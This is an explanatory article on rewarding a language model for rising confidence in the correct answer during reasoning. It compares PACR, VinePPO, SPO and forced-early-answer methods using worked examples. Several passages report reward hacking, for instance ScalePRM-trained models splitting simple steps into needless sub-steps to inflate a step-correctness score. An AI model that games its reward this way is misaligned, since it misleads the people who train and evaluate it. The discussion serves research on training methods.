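# Rewarding rising confidence during language-model reasoning, and what this assumes about calibration

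## What problem do confidence rewards address?

A confidence reward is a training signal for a language model, based on how probable the correct answer becomes as the model works towards it. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a model produces text, a program scores it, and an update makes high-scoring text more likely. Most reinforcement learning on reasoning problems scores only the final answer, but confidence rewards add a score for the reasoning that leads to it. The published experiments use open models of roughly 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, and the methods differ considerably in what they measure.

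### The outcome-only reward and GRPO

A language model can be trained on questions whose answers a computer can check. Before each answer, the model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought or trace, which is often thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A program then extracts the model's final answer, compares it with the known correct answer, called the gold answer, and gives an outcome-only reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

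The checker can be simple. *PACR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which introduced one of the main confidence rewards, describes a checker that strips whitespace and punctuation and allows for numerical tolerance before looking for a match. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with one reward for accuracy and another for format (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*). A fixed rule is also less vulnerable than a neural-network judge to reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without doing the task.

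The usual algorithm for turning these scores into model updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network to predict, at every token, how much reward is still to come. That network is typically about as large as the model, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token earns a reward. Instead of training this network, GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each question and uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

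Suppose the model writes eight answers to one question and two are correct. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus this average, which is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for a correct answer and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 for a wrong one. The update raises the probability of the text in the two correct traces with a weight of 0.75, and lowers the probability of the text in the six wrong ones with a weight of 0.25. The advantages in a group always add up to zero (here 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0).

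The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, about 0.43 here, which gives 1.73 and −0.58. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object that this gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. For a question that the model solves with probability p, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the weight on a small improvement as 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01. Liu and colleagues' variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division, and Yoon and colleagues train with that variant. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (SPAE), also omit the division when they compare answers within a group. Both confidence rewards therefore start from advantages of 0.75 and −0.25.

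### One number for a whole trace

The advantage of 0.75 applies to every token of a correct trace. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives this from first principles. When the reward comes only at the end, the formula does not depend on a token's position in the trace. If a trace succeeds because of one good step in the middle, the update reinforces the preamble and filler as strongly as that step. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

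Wu and colleagues give an example of an outcome-only reward penalizing correct reasoning. The question asks for the largest possible real part of a complex expression, and the correct answer is 540. A model trained with a refinement of GRPO reached 540 after 1,962 tokens, then spent another 4,172 tokens checking, abandoned 540 and answered 555. An outcome-only reward gives this trace a 0, so the update lowers the probability of the tokens that derived the correct answer as well as those that abandoned it. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, point out that rewarding only the final answer can also encourage solutions that reach the right answer through incorrect working.

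GRPO is a version of REINFORCE, a much older algorithm, so its updates still point in the right direction on average. A filler phrase that doesn't affect the outcome appears in both good and bad traces, and over enough samples the updates to its probability cancel out. But this takes many samples, because a single group contains a little information about the step that mattered and a lot of noise from thousands of tokens that didn't.

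Larger groups help only partly. Mishra and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics using groups of two, four or eight answers. At every group size, the gradient (the direction in which an update moves the model's parameters) had an effective rank of about two, meaning that nearly all the movement lay along two independent directions. A group of two can't exceed that rank, so only the results for four and eight are informative. The model still learned faster with larger groups, but the low rank fits the view that sampling more answers sharpens the comparison between traces and adds no information about the steps inside them.

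A second problem is that hard questions often produce no update. If all eight answers are wrong, the average reward is 0 and so is every advantage, so the model learns nothing from the group. (There is also no update if all eight are right, but then there is less to learn.) For a question that the model solves 5% of the time, the chance that all eight samples fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If the model never produces a correct answer, reinforcement learning has no signal to improve it with, as Liu and colleagues note.

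*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong and samples more questions until the batch is full. Adding this step, after several other changes to GRPO, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50 points. However, the model learns nothing from the discarded failures. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) observes that with a fixed group size, hard questions are the most likely to be discarded, which biases training towards questions of medium difficulty.

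Sampling the same question until it yields at least one success and one failure can also take many samples. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number as 1/(p(1−p)) − 1, where p is the model's success rate on the question. This is 3 for a question that the model solves half the time, 20 at a success rate of 5%, and 100 at 1%. The failures all get a reward of 0, whether a trace went wrong only in its last line of arithmetic or was nonsense from the start.

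### Scoring the steps with another model

The obvious remedy is a dense reward, given at many points in a trace. The standard way to get one is a process reward model, a separate network that scores each reasoning step. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO that uses one, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from the end of its own step onwards. But the scorer is hard to train. Having people label individual steps is slow and expensive. The automatic alternative is to sample many completions from each step and count how many end well, which Cui and colleagues say requires about ten times as many samples. They add that it is often unclear what a correct step even is, since a wrong turn can help by ruling out a branch. The scorer can also be hacked, because if it stays fixed while the model changes, it will eventually give high scores to worthless output. *Reinforcement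 Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that summing imperfect step scores magnifies the errors a model can exploit.

PRIME, the method of Cui and colleagues, gets step-by-step scores without step labels. It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which trains a second language model to separate right answers from wrong ones, using only a label for each whole answer. The score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the text's probability under this second model and its probability under a frozen reference model. Because the log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, the score for the whole answer splits into one score per token without extra computation. PRIME keeps the second model up to date by retraining it on every batch with the right-or-wrong labels the checker already produces.

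After 240 training steps on a 7-billion-parameter model, PRIME averaged 41.0 across seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9 for outcome rewards alone, though the two tied at 20.0 on AIME 2024. But PRIME requires updating one extra network during training and running another that is frozen. The labels cover only whole answers, so there is no label for checking whether a particular token's score is sensible.

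*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) redistributes GRPO's credit among the tokens of a trace according to a measure of their sensitivity. The checker still decides the direction of the update. Because the method only reweights the existing advantage, which is zero when every answer in a group is wrong, such a group presumably still provides no training signal.

### Measuring confidence in the middle of a trace

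A language model assigns a probability to any text that might come next, including the gold answer, and confidence rewards use this probability to score reasoning steps. The trainer cuts a trace at some point, appends a phrase such as "So the final answer is", and measures the gold answer's probability there. This is a forced early answer, or probe. A step presumably helped if it raised this probability and hurt if it lowered it. The method needs no step labels or second network, and it can still detect progress in a failed trace that came close.

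The probe measures the model's chance of answering correctly if it has to answer immediately, not its chance if it keeps reasoning. Before any reasoning, a model might give a probability of 0.02 to the correct answer to a competition problem, even though it solves that problem most of the time when it can work through it.

One way to measure the model's confidence is to use the token probabilities of the gold answer directly. Suppose the gold answer is 540, which takes up three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, each given the ones before. The probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.68, and Yoon and colleagues use its logarithm. Wu and colleagues average the token probabilities instead, which gives 0.88 for the same answer and doesn't shrink as answers get longer. Neither method needs sampling once the trace and the probe are in place. However,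 both score only one spelling of the answer. If the gold answer is "1/2" and the model is about to write "0.5", the measured confidence will be low even though the checker would accept "0.5".

The other way to measure confidence is to have the model answer several times and count how many answers are correct. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut each trace at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and sample several forced answers at each. If three out of eight match the gold answer, the confidence is 0.375. Counting can handle different spellings of the same answer because the checker can judge each sample, but it takes more compute and is coarse, because eight samples can only give multiples of 0.125.

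Confidence readings also differ in which answer they refer to. Gold-anchored confidence is the probability the model gives to the gold answer. Self-anchored confidence is how sure the model is of its own current answer, right or wrong. When auditing existing models, Gai and colleagues count how many forced answers agree with the model's own final answer, but in training they use agreement with the gold answer. Wu and colleagues compute both kinds of confidence at every probe. Their self-anchored measure takes the entropy of the model's short answers, which measures how widely its probability is spread over possible tokens, and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The result is 0.25 if the model splits its probability evenly between four tokens and close to 1 if it is nearly certain of one token.

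Gold-anchored confidence, the probability a model gives the gold answer, can be low while self-anchored confidence, which measures how concentrated the model's probability is on any answer, is high. For example, two traces might both give the gold answer a probability of 0.05, but one spreads the remaining probability thinly over dozens of candidates while the other puts 0.90 on a single wrong number. Gold-anchored confidence is the same for both, even though only the second model has settled on an answer. Self-anchored confidence is much higher for the second, but it would be just as high if the 0.90 were on the correct answer. Because self-anchored confidence doesn't require a gold answer, it can also be used after training, when none is available.

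### Calibration

All of these readings are probabilities that a model produces, and they can be wrong. Calibration is how closely such probabilities match how often the answers are right. If a model gives each of 100 answers a probability of 0.8 and 80 of them are correct, it is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are correct, it is overconfident, and if 95 are correct, it is underconfident. A single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated, because calibration is a property of a collection of answers.

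A low probability on the correct answer doesn't prove that a model is badly calibrated. On a hard question, 0.05 may be appropriate. A calibration test must also include the wrong candidates, and check whether about one in twenty of all the answers given 0.05 are correct. Good calibration isn't enough to make confidence useful for training, either. A model that is right half the time and assigns 0.5 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a trainer couldn't use its confidence to identify which reasoning step helped.

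### A trace in numbers

A small invented example makes the comparison with GRPO concrete. A model solves a problem in five steps of equal length and ends with the correct answer. A probe before the first step and after each of the five gives these gold-anchored readings:

| Point in the trace | Probability of the gold answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 0.02 | |
| After step 1 | 0.05 | +0.03 |
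| After step 2 | 0.40 | +0.35 |
| After step 3 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| After step 4 | 0.90 | +0.60 |
| After step 5 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

The confidence gain is the change in confidence at each step. If this trace is one of the two correct answers in the group of eight, GRPO gives all five steps the same advantage of 0.75. The gains, however, suggest that step 4 contributed most, followed by step 2, and that step 3 was a setback.

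It is much less clear whether step 3 deserves a penalty. The step may contain an error that step 4 repaired, or it may be a sensible check that briefly put the answer in doubt. If each confidence reading comes from eight sampled answers, the dip in confidence may also be sampling noise, since the difference between two such readings has a standard error of about 0.24, more than twice the size of the dip.

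## How does a rising probability of the correct answer become a reward?

Probing the invented five-step trace gave six readings of the gold answer's probability, and the obvious way to use them is to reward each rise. Yoon and colleagues do this with Progressively Ascending Confidence Reward (PACR), which has two variants. Sparse-PACR counts the steps that made the gold answer more probable, while Dense-PACR also accounts for the size of each increase. Both add this confidence signal, with a small weight, to the outcome-only reward.

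### From a trace to confidence gains

PACR first cuts the trace into steps. A new step starts at every line break and after every full stop followed by a space, and any fragment shorter than five tokens joins the step before it. This is crude, since a passing remark counts as a step just as a long calculation does. *PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that extends the method to questions about images, discusses two alternatives. One is to teach the model to write "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, which requires supervised training first. The other is to cut the trace where the model is unsure of its next token, on the theory that these are the real decision points. *PDCR* keeps the line-break rule because it is simple and keeps the comparison with PACR fair.

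PACR then probes the trace after each step by appending the words "So the final answer is \boxed{". (\boxed is a typesetting command that draws a box around text, and models trained on mathematics usually put their final answer in one.) Each reading is the sum of the log-probabilities of the gold answer's tokens, which is −0.38 in the earlier example of 540. PACR takes the first reading after the question, before any reasoning.

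The confidence gain of step k is therefore a difference between logarithms:

Cₖ = ln pₖ − ln pₖ₋₁

Here pₖ is the probability of the gold answer after step k. For the five-step trace, the gains are 0.92, 2.08, −0.29, 1.10 and 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives step 2 the largest reward instead of step 4, which had the largest rise by simple subtraction (0.60). A difference between logarithms measures a ratio, and step 2 multiplied the probability by eight while step 4 only tripled it. Step 1 raised the probability by only 0.03 but gets 0.92, almost as much as step 4. A step that raised the gold answer's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand would get 2.30, more than any step in this trace. This sensitivity is useful on hard questions, where the gold answer may stay improbable for most of the trace. It also means that a large part of the reward can come from changes that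 make no practical difference to whether the model would answer correctly.

PACR adds a moderate amount of computation because it only has to run the model again over existing traces. In *PDCR*, Yoon and colleagues put the computation for a PACR training step at about 1.5 times that for a GRPO step.

### Sparse-PACR

Sparse-PACR gives each trace one score, the share of its steps that have a positive gain. Four of the five steps qualify here, so the score is 0.8. Yoon and colleagues tried several weights and settled on 0.9 for the outcome and 0.1 for the confidence score:

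reward = 0.9 × outcome + 0.1 × share of steps with Cₖ > 0

The five-step trace ends in the right answer, so its reward is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98. With these weights, a wrong trace gets at most 0.1 and a correct one gets at least 0.9. The confidence score can therefore give traces with the same outcome different rewards, but it can't raise a wrong trace's reward above a correct one's.

The rest works as in GRPO. Suppose the other correct trace in the group of eight scores 0.6 and the six wrong ones average 0.5. The average reward is then 0.28, and the two correct traces get advantages of 0.70 and 0.68. Under the outcome-only reward, both got 0.75.

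When all eight answers are wrong, the outcome term is the same for every trace and only the confidence term can differ. A failed trace with a score of 0.7, in a group that averages 0.5, gets an advantage of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The advantage stays this small because Yoon and colleagues train with Dr. GRPO. The original GRPO would divide by the group's standard deviation, which is also tiny in such a group, and so would enlarge these differences to the size of an ordinary advantage.

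Sparse-PACR still gives every token in a trace the same advantage, including those in step 3, where confidence fell, so it doesn't solve the credit-assignment problem within the trace. It also uses only the sign of each gain, so the rise from 0.90 to 0.95 in step 5 counts as much as the eightfold rise in step 2.

### Dense-PACR

Dense-PACR gives each step its own number, built from the gain at that step and all the gains after it:

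Gₖ = Cₖ + γCₖ₊₁ + γ²Cₖ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a step shares in later gains. At γ = 0 each step gets only its own gain, and at γ = 1 it gets the full sum of everything that follows. Yoon and colleagues list their learning rate, batch size and weights, but not the value of γ. It makes a considerable difference, as the five-step trace shows:

| Step | Gain | G with γ = 1 | G with γ = 0.5 |
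|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 3.86 | 2.02 |
| 2 | 2.08 | 2.94 | 2.22 |
| 3 | −0.29 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without discounting, the readings in the middle cancel. If n is the last step, then

Gₖ = (ln pₖ − ln pₖ₋₁) + (ln pₖ₊₁ − ln pₖ) + … + (ln pₙ − ln pₙ₋₁) = ln pₙ − ln pₖ₋₁

For step 1 this is ln 0.95 − ln 0.02 = ln 47.5 = 3.86, and for step 4 it is ln 0.95 − ln 0.30 = 1.15. The result for step k depends only on the probability readings at the start of that step and at the end of the trace. If step 3 had dropped the probability to 0.001 and step 4 had restored it to 0.90, step 3 would still get 0.86.

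PACR is meant to reward individual steps, but the term ln pₖ₋₁ is fixed before the model starts writing step k, so it can't favour one version of that step over another. In a plain policy-gradient update, the undiscounted sums would on average push the model in the same direction as a single reward at the end, equal to the log-probability of the gold answer. Measuring the probability after each step could make the updates less noisy, but it wouldn't change what the model is learning to do. Any preference between two paths that end at the same probability has to come from discounting or from the way PACR rescales the sums.

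### Scaling the sums, and why PACR avoids penalties

The sums are in units of log-probability and can vary widely from question to question. Dense-PACR therefore compares the eight traces at each step number. The lowest sum at that step becomes 0, the highest becomes 1, and the rest fall in proportion between them:

scaled value = (G − lowest G) / (highest G − lowest G)

Suppose the sums from step 4 onwards are 2.40, 1.15, 0.60, 0.20, 0.00, −0.50, −1.25 and −1.60, and the five-step trace has the sum 1.15. The scaled value of that sum is (1.15 + 1.60) / 4.00 = 0.69. Dense-PACR adds this to the ordinary advantage with the same weights as before, so the tokens in step 4 get 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.74.

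The scaled value is never negative, and Yoon and colleagues chose it for that reason. They want the confidence signal to encourage good steps without punishing the others, and they leave punishment to the outcome reward, which applies it only when the final answer is wrong. To test the choice, they replaced the scaling with a leave-one-out baseline, a common alternative that subtracts the average of the other seven sums. A step with a below-average sum then gets a negative value. For four of the eight traces, the two methods give:

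| Trace | G at step 4 | Scaled from 0 to 1 | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest in the group | 2.40 | 1.00 | 2.60 |
| The five-step trace | 1.15 | 0.69 | 1.17 |
| A middling trace | 0.00 | 0.40 | −0.14 |
| Lowest in the group | −1.60 | 0.00 | −1.97 |

The model learned faster at first with the leave-one-out baseline but soon stopped improving. It learned more slowly with scaling from 0 to 1 but ended with higher accuracy. Yoon and colleagues conclude that penalties discourage weak steps too strongly, so the model settles on a way of reasoning before it has explored enough.

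That may be right, but the comparison changes both the signs of the values and their size. In the example, the leave-one-out values span 4.57 and the scaled values span 1, so at the same weight the confidence signal is more than four times as strong. A signal that strong could produce the same quick start and early plateau even if the negative signs had no effect. Theory also gives a reason to doubt that the signs matter much. Adding a constant to every advantage leaves the average update unchanged, because a model can't make all possible continuations more probable at once. Values from −0.5 to 0.5 should therefore give the same average update as values from 0 to 1, although the noise would differ. A run with centred values of the same size as the scaled ones would have separated the two explanations, but Yoon and colleagues don't report one.

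The scaling always stretches the group's sums to the full range from 0 to 1, however small their differences. If eight poor attempts have sums between 0.00 and 0.02, the best still gets 1. The scaling can also reward a step after which confidence fell, provided it fell further in the other traces. Because the traces differ in length, PACR counts a missing step as a sum of zero. When one trace runs longer than the other seven, its sum is compared with seven zeros, so any positive sum scales to 1 and any negative sum to 0.

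It isn't entirely clear which traces and steps PACR compares. In the 2025 paper, it scales each step against the step with the same number in the other traces. In *PDCR*, Yoon and colleagues describe the same method as using a single minimum and maximum across all steps of all traces, which would change the signal a great deal. Early steps usually have more confidence left to gain, so their undiscounted sums are larger (3.86 for step 1 of the example, and 0.05 for step 5), and a common scale would tend to favour them whatever they contain. Comparing by step number avoids this, but the fourth sentence of one trace may serve a quite different purpose from the fourth sentence of another.

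*PDCR* addresses a weakness of the common scale. When a model reasons about images, about 31% of its steps describe the picture and the rest reason from that description, so the extremes of the scale come mostly from the reasoning steps. The method sorts the steps by how much less probable their wording becomes when a blank white image replaces the real one, and scales each kind separately. As a control, Yoon and colleagues also sorted the steps at random. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the real sorting averaged 52.9 on seven benchmarks and the random sorting 52.3. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 45.2 and 44.1. Which steps share a scale therefore seems to matter, though not by much.

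The weights also affect whether training can reinforce a step in a wrong trace. In PACR's experiments, the confidence term adds at most 0.1 to an advantage. If one of eight answers is right, the outcome term of a wrong trace is 0.9 × (−0.125) = −0.11, so even its best step ends slightly below zero. *PDCR* weights the outcome term by 0.7 and the confidence term by 0.3, and divides the outcome advantage by the standard deviation. The outcome term is then 0.7 × (−0.38) = −0.26, and the best step of a wrong trace ends at about +0.04. The update makes that step more likely even though the trace failed, which is desirable in a reward for partial progress if the rise in confidence reflects progress.

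### Does confidence rise more in good reasoning?

Yoon and colleagues offer three observations to show that a model's confidence in the correct answer rises as it reasons. They made these observations on open models, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, before any training with PACR. They also prove that when the model can already see the correct answer, the steps it writes don't lower its log-confidence in that answer on average.

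For the first observation, each model wrote one trace per question for a large set of reasoning tasks. Yoon and colleagues calculated the share of steps with a positive gain, the same number that Sparse-PACR uses, and found that it was higher in traces that ended correctly than in those that didn't.

Some of this difference is unavoidable. A correct trace usually states the gold answer near the end, which raises that answer's probability, while a wrong trace gives a different answer, which lowers it. Question difficulty may also contribute, because with one trace per question, the correct traces come mostly from easier questions, where confidence may rise more smoothly anyway. GRPO compares eight traces of the same question, so a fairer test would also compare correct and incorrect traces of the same question.

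The second observation is better evidence than the first because it addresses the first of these problems by comparing only traces that reach the correct answer. GPT-5 read each question and its reasoning and scored the logic from 0 (nonsensical) to 5 (fully sound), with instructions to ignore whether the answer was right. Yoon and colleagues used its judgments to divide the traces into coherent ones and spurious ones, which reached the right answer through flawed or irrelevant steps. The coherent traces had a higher share of positive gains. Gai and colleagues, a separate group, also find that the way confidence changes over a trace can indicate flawed reasoning.

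The judge is the weak point, because Yoon and colleagues don't report checking GPT-5's logic scores against human ones. They did make such a check in *PDCR*, where GPT-5 labelled steps as visual or textual. Its agreement with two human experts on 100 steps was 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But deciding whether a sentence describes a picture is much easier than deciding whether a mathematical argument has a gap.

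For their third observation, about the size of the gains, Yoon and colleagues drew random pairs of steps from correct traces and asked GPT-5 which step in each pair contributed more. GPT-5 picked the step with the larger gain more often than chance would predict. In their main example, a model working on a problem about a cubic equation introduces Vieta's formulas, which link an equation's roots to its coefficients, in its seventh step. The gain at that step is +4.83, meaning the gold answer became about 125 times more probable. The routine algebra steps around it had much smaller gains.

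This result is less impressive than it sounds because GPT-5 was told to choose the step that did more to increase the likelihood of the model's predicted answer, and to prefer steps that move the reasoning closer to that answer or settle on it. In a correct trace the predicted answer is the gold answer, so GPT-5 was estimating, by reading, almost the same thing that the confidence gain measures. Their agreement suggests that the probe works as intended, but it is weaker evidence about whether the steps with large gains are the clever ones.

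The other examples show the same pattern. In a currency problem, GPT-OSS-20B plans two divisions and a subtraction in its fourth step and carries out the first division in its seventh. The division gets +5.81, more than Vieta's formulas got. In a problem about factorizing x⁸ + 3x⁴ − 4, Yoon and colleagues identify the key step as splitting the polynomial into (x⁴ − 1)(x⁴ + 4), but that step gets only +1.08. Because the probe makes the model answer immediately, the large gain can come at the insight or several steps later, when the model does the arithmetic.

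### What happens once the model trains on the signal

All three observations come from models that had never been rewarded for rising confidence. In those models, a steady rise goes together with sound reasoning, presumably because sound steps make the answer easier to reach. Training then rewards the rise itself, so the model would earn the same reward for producing it in some other way. The correlation measured before training doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to produce the rise through sound reasoning. Yoon and colleagues also switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the traces could change freely.

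*ScalePRM* (2025) gives an example of this with a different step reward. A separate model judged each step, and 40% of the reward came from the average correctness of the steps. During training, the models began to break simple operations into needless sub-steps that were each easy to get right, which inflated a measure that is sensible for ordinary solutions. The training reward rose steadily, but this version scored worst of all those tested. Sparse-PACR's score is also an average over steps, but the quantity it averages is harder to manipulate than a judge's verdict on trivial arithmetic.

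Experiments show that rewards of this family change the traces. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests the log-probability of the reference answer at the end of the trace, which is the reward that the undiscounted sums in Dense-PACR reduce to. With this reward, the chain of thought became shorter at the start of training in every setting. On questions with checkable answers, neither ordinary outcome rewards nor rewards based on the plain probability had this effect. The logarithm may be responsible because it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a long trace that leads the model to a wrong answer can receive a very large penalty.

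Yoon and colleagues report in *PDCR* that models trained with either of their confidence rewards wrote considerably shorter traces than models trained with GRPO. They count this as a benefit because the trained model takes less compute to run. But the training may have removed padding or useful checks, and we can't tell which from length alone. Repeating GPT-5's logic scoring on traces from the trained models would help settle this, but neither *PACR* nor *PDCR* reports doing so.

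## How does forcing early answers measure progress?

Since the 1990s, reinforcement-learning researchers have used the same cancellation that occurs in PACR's undiscounted sums to give a learner hints without changing what it ought to learn. Several methods now apply this idea to language models. They give each point in a trace a potential, a number meant to express how promising that point is, and reward the model for moving to points of higher potential. To estimate a potential, they have the model produce answers and count the correct ones. Some methods let the model finish its reasoning first, while others make it answer immediately, and the two estimates measure different things.

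### Potential-based reward shaping

Extra rewards for progress can backfire. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a program being trained to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. It earned a reward for moving closer but received no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper those slides present, give a form of extra reward that avoids this. For a move from state s to state s′, the learner gets

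F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is the potential and γ is the discount factor the task already uses. The cyclist still earns a reward for approaching the goal, but now loses it when riding away. With γ = 1, the rewards over a full circle sum to zero.

The same thing happens over a whole episode. Adding up the extra rewards, each with its discount, gives

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

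When the extra rewards are added up, every potential between the first state and the last cancels. The first state is the question, which the model doesn't choose. If the potential of the last state is zero, the extra rewards change the total for every possible trace by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best way of behaving stays the same. *TACO* (2026), which applies shaping to models that use external tools, states that the best achievable return from any state s falls by Φ(s) whatever the model does next, so the ranking of its options doesn't change.

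The result holds even if the potential is badly wrong. Wiewiora shows why in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. A learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential built into its initial estimates. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, which speeds up learning if it is good and has to be unlearned if it is bad. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other form of extra reward may make a worse policy look best unless one assumes more about the task.

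The guarantee has conditions, most of which are hard to meet in language-model training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that in tasks of finite length, the potential of every final state must be zero. A nonzero final potential is harmless, though, if it equals the outcome reward R, which is 1 or 0. This normally holds once a trace has stated its answer, because a forced answer will then repeat it. If the shaping term has weight α and γ = 1, the total is R + α(R − Φ(s₀)), which ranks traces as R does. Other final potentials can change the ranking. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned score for reasoning quality as its potential. Under GRPO, the shaping terms reduce to the score of the finished response, so the intermediate scores drop out and the final one stays in the reward.

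The shaping term must also use the same discount as the rest of the return, as *Length Value Model* (2026) notes. PACR breaks this condition whenever its γ is below 1, because it calculates gains without multiplying the new reading by γ. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that its own rewards, which omit the same correction, carry no guarantee.

*Length Value Model* recommends keeping the potential fixed during training, while *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 result that the guarantee holds even if the potential changes. In the methods here, the potential does change, because the model being trained produces the answers. But all the readings within one trace can come from the same version of the model, and then they still cancel.

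### Letting the model finish

The natural choice of potential is the probability that the model will eventually answer correctly if it continues from this point. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the value of the state. PPO's second network is meant to predict this value, but Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found in *VinePPO* that it predicts poorly and barely beat random choice when ranking alternative next steps.

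VinePPO replaces the value network with sampling. A trainer can restart a language model from any earlier step by feeding it the partial text, which usually isn't possible with a robot. At each step, the model writes several complete continuations, and the share that end correctly is the estimated value. The step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. If six of nine continuations succeed after a step and three of nine succeeded before it, the advantage is 6/9 − 3/9 ≈ 0.33. The model doesn't train on these continuations.

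This difference estimates how much the step changed the chance of success, which is the goal of credit assignment. The estimate is noisy, but it is right on average even with a single continuation per point. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps in solutions to competition problems change the chance of success little or not at all. In their main example, one step is decisive, and the model always succeeds from there.

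The drawback is that the model has to generate many more tokens. Suppose a trace has 4,000 tokens in eight equal segments, and the model writes eight continuations from the start of each segment. If each continuation is as long as the rest of the original trace from that point, the model generates 144,000 tokens, or 36 times the length of the trace.

*Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO; Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by measuring at fewer points. It divides the trace into segments that each contain the same number of tokens the model gave a low probability, since those are the places where the trace could have gone differently. In the main experiment, each segment contains five such tokens, and SPO estimates the value at each boundary from nine continuations. Segments with two such tokens worked slightly better than segments with five, and segments with a hundred worked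 much worse.

For long traces even this takes too much compute, so SPO builds a tree. The model writes six openings to a question, six continuations of each opening, and six endings for each continuation, which makes 216 complete traces. The value of a branch is the average value of the branches below it, and its advantage is its value minus the average value of its siblings. The model also trains on the samples used to measure value.

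On grade-school word problems, a 1.1-billion-parameter model reached 56.7% with SPO and 45.7% with GRPO. Not all of this gain comes from better credit assignment, because SPO also restricts the update to low-probability tokens. When Guo and colleagues added that restriction to GRPO, its score rose to 53.6%. SPO leads by 3.1 points when both methods use the restriction and by 9.3 points (55.0% against 45.7%) when neither does. The benefits of the two changes therefore overlap a good deal, and a trainer could get most of the improvement with less computation by adding only the restriction to GRPO. On longer reasoning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the tree scored 73.6% on a set of 500 competition problems, against 62.0% for GRPO, when both had 2,000 tokens to answer. With 32,000 tokens, the scores were 84.8% and 84.0%. Training with the tree seems to have helped the model reach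 answers in fewer tokens more than it helped it solve new problems.

### Making the model answer now

Forcing an early answer takes far less compute. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (MRT), cut a trace, append a passage that begins "Time is up", and have the model write an answer from what it already has. They divide traces into episodes, stretches of reasoning that end when the model writes something like "Wait" or "Alternatively". The progress of an episode is the success rate of forced answers after it minus the rate before it.

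Qu and colleagues first used forced answers to examine a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1. The answers improved steadily over traces with six to ten episodes, but not over traces with 41 to 45 episodes, where they sometimes got worse. Taking several forced answers early and choosing the most common one was often more accurate than letting the model continue. They argue that outcome-only training rewards a correct final answer, whether or not each stretch of reasoning makes progress towards it.

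*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) also forces early answers, but limits each to 16 tokens, enough for a number and little else. MRT's forced answers can include some further working, because its "Time is up" passage invites a step-by-step explanation and, in the analysis of the 32-billion-parameter model, each answer could run to 4,096 tokens. With SHAPE's limit, eight answers at each of eight points take at most 1,024 tokens, compared with 144,000 for the full continuations in the example above.

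The saving has a price, because being able to answer now is not the same as being on course to succeed. The two can differ widely for most of a trace, as in this invented case:

| Point in the trace | Success if the model keeps reasoning | Success if it must answer now |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing a method | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| After choosing the right substitution | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| After a page of algebra | 0.85 | 0.15 |
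| After the final arithmetic | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The choice of method gets a credit of 0.50 with full continuations but only 0.01 with forced answers, while the credit for the arithmetic rises from 0.10 to 0.80. Forced answers give almost no credit to the decision that made success likely, because the model still had a page of algebra to do when it was forced to answer.

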